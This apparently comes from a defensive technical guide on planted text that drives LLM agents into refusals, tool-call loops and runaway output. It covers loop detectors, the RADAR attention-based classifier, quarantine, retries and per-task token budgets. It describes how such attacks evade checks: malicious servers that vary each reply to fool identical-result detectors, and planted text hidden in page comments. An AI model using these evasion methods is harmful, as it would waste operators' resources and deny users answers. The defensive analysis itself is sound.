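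LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs of connected steps, limits the number of steps an agent can take. LangChain, the company that makes it, says an agent that reaches the limit unexpectedly probably contains a cycle, but that complex graphs may reach it in normal use. Developers can raise the limit. In the forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a user reports that the resulting error discards everything the agent had produced so far. A user under attack then gets no answer instead of a slow one. An older LangChain guide, *How to return state before hitting recursion limit*, shows how an agent can track its remaining steps and return what it has before they run out.

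Legitimate work can trigger either kind of detector. An agent may make identical calls because it is rerunning tests after each edit or waiting for an upload. Comparing results as well as calls avoids flagging the agent running tests, whose results change, but still flags the one waiting for the upload, whose results stay the same. Tables, song lyrics and contracts also repeat phrases.

OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes a guard of this kind. It is normally on, but it acts only after the harness has condensed a long conversation and retried. If the agent then repeats a call with the same arguments and gets the same result, the guard ends the run. A broader detector, which looks for repeated patterns in the recent history of tool calls, is off by default. PraisonAI's *Loop Detection* lists three patterns: a repeated call, a status check that keeps returning the same result, and two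 calls that alternate. The detector warns the agent at a lower threshold and blocks the call at a higher one.

These methods could easily miss the malicious server in *Beyond Max Tokens*. Its replies report progress, so they can all differ. An attacker who knows that a detector looks for identical results can also change one character in each reply. Counting the total tokens for the task doesn't depend on whether the replies match.

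A reply in a Google developer forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, advises against answering every repeated call with a "duplicate call" error, since the errors can become part of the loop. It recommends saving the last calls and results and having a person decide whether to resume. Loops, like refusals, need a baseline because they can happen without an attacker. In *Gemini 2.5-flash stuck in a tool call loop*, a user describes rare but repeatable cases in which the model kept calling one tool with the same parameters.

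### RADAR

Phrase counters miss a model that keeps raising the same doubt in new words. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced RADAR, which is designed to distinguish this from literal looping while the model is still writing. It sorts responses into four states: direct answering; effective reflection, in which the model reconsiders up to five times and makes progress; excessive reflection, in which it reconsiders more than five times and adds little; and persistent looping, in which it repeats the same words until it reaches its output cap.

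RADAR works from the model's attention weights. One measure tracks how attention divides between the prompt and the model's own output. As a loop developed, attention shifted towards the recent output. The other measure compares tokens that occur in both places. Let $q_P(v)$ be token $v$'s share of the attention that goes to the prompt, and $q_G(v)$ its share of the attention that goes to the output. The similarity is

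$$C=1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_v\left|q_P(v)-q_G(v)\right|$$

averaged over the model's layers. It is 1 if every shared token gets the same share in both places. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one of five open models in the study, the average was 0.81 for direct answers, 0.71 for effective reflection, 0.39 for loops and 0.12 for excessive reflection. On GLM-4.7-Flash, loops averaged 0.75, close to normal responses, so the similarity alone would have missed many of them.

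A simple classifier combines the two measures with the length of the response so far. It assigned the right state to 89.8% of responses on average, ranging from 84.3% to 93.8% across models. On ordinary econometrics questions, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

The classifier often gave a warning before repetition began. On questions with a missing premise, its combined probability for the two unhealthy states passed 50% after about 450 tokens on average, while repetition began after about 4,450. Waiting for 90% confidence delayed detection to about 1,600 tokens on these questions, and until after repetition had started on two other attacks.

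These timings cover only successful attacks, so they don't measure false alarms. At the 50% threshold, RADAR's accuracy in separating healthy from unhealthy responses was 75 to 91%, depending on the model. If RADAR wrongly flagged even 5% of healthy responses, it would raise about 500 false alarms a day for an assistant that handles 10,000 daily requests.

RADAR can also move the model's attention back towards a normal pattern. This lowered the share of attacks that ended in a loop from 37.0% to 27.2% on average and raised accuracy on ordinary questions from 67.5% to 71.5%, though the paper's conclusion gives the starting loop rate as 36.8%. On one model, Zhang and colleagues compared RADAR with a ban on repeating any sequence of three tokens. The ban ended every loop but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 66.4% to 58.4%. RADAR kept accuracy at 65.6% but left 40% of the attacks looping.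 AUSteer, an existing method that adjusts the model's activations, did slightly better than RADAR on both measures.

RADAR needs the attention weights, so a company that runs an open model could use it, but a developer who uses a commercial model through an API could not. The attacks in the study were also prompts from the user, not planted text. It is unclear how RADAR would classify a planted Sudoku, since the model would be making real progress on a task the user never set.

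### Responding, and budgets per task

Once the operator has identified a suspect source, they should quarantine it first, because a retry may otherwise fetch the same text again. Quarantine means keeping the source out of searches and caches while saving a copy for tests. Quarantining a whole page also blocks any useful content on it, which may be what the attacker wants. For example, someone who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI summaries could post planted text as a comment beneath them. It is better to remove only the planted passage, if someone can find it.

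The harness then removes the text from affected conversations and saved memories and retries the request. The retry is also a small paired test. If a request fails three times with the source and succeeds three times without it, the source is probably the cause. The new answer may lack information found only in that source, so the assistant should tell the user which source it left out.

If the retry fails, another model, an ordinary search engine or a person can take over. Another model helps only if it reacts differently to the text and has capacity left. Anthropic's service, for example, returns the original refusal if the fallback model has reached its rate limit. The fallback model is most likely to reach that limit when an attack causes many refusals at once.

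A budget for each task limits the damage from anything the detectors miss. It should cover tokens, tool calls, time and money for the whole task, not for each response. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers limit the turns, output tokens and total tokens of a run. Each limit has its own stop reason, so developers can tell from the log which one ended the run.

Retries can multiply a token budget. If a run may use 60,000 tokens and the budget resets on each of three retries, the task can use 240,000. The total also grows when an agent hands work to other agents that have their own budgets.

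The operator can use past tasks to set the budget. If 99% of successful tasks of one kind use fewer than 40,000 tokens, a limit of 60,000 will stop few legitimate ones. If a typical task uses 8,000 tokens, this limit also caps the amplification factor at 7.5. The operator should exclude suspected attacks from the usage data, or a slow attack could gradually raise the limit. When a task has used perhaps 80% of its budget, the harness can tell the model to stop calling tools and report what it has found, so that the user gets a partial answer instead of an error.

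### OWASP, MITRE and published rates

Security catalogues cover parts of this problem. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes "unbounded consumption" in its list for language-model applications. Feiglin and colleagues summarise this entry as excessive or uncontrolled use of a model that degrades or denies a service. They place agent loops that set off runaway computation under another entry, "excessive agency". Both entries fit runaway generation better than refusals, which use hardly any computing.

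MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has separate entries for denial of service, driving up a victim's costs, and prompt injection. A report on a single page containing hidden instructions might therefore need to cite two or three of them. ATLAS does not measure how often such attacks happen.

No provider appears to publish how often planted text causes refusals or runaway output in its live service. Anthropic does measure how often its filters wrongly block requests. It charges for a refusal that arrives before any output only in three policy categories, including biology, where it found low volumes of false positives as of September 2026. But Anthropic doesn't give the rates. (The policy also means that planted text about dangerous biology can cost a developer both the answer and the price of the input.)

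Some providers report how often a new model refuses harmless test prompts, but those prompts are not live traffic, so an operator whose assistant refuses 1.5% of its requests has no comparable outside figure. For runaway generation, Zhang and colleagues note that studies use different measures and have no standard evaluation. They propose reporting the model's behaviour, the hardware load and the effect on the application together.
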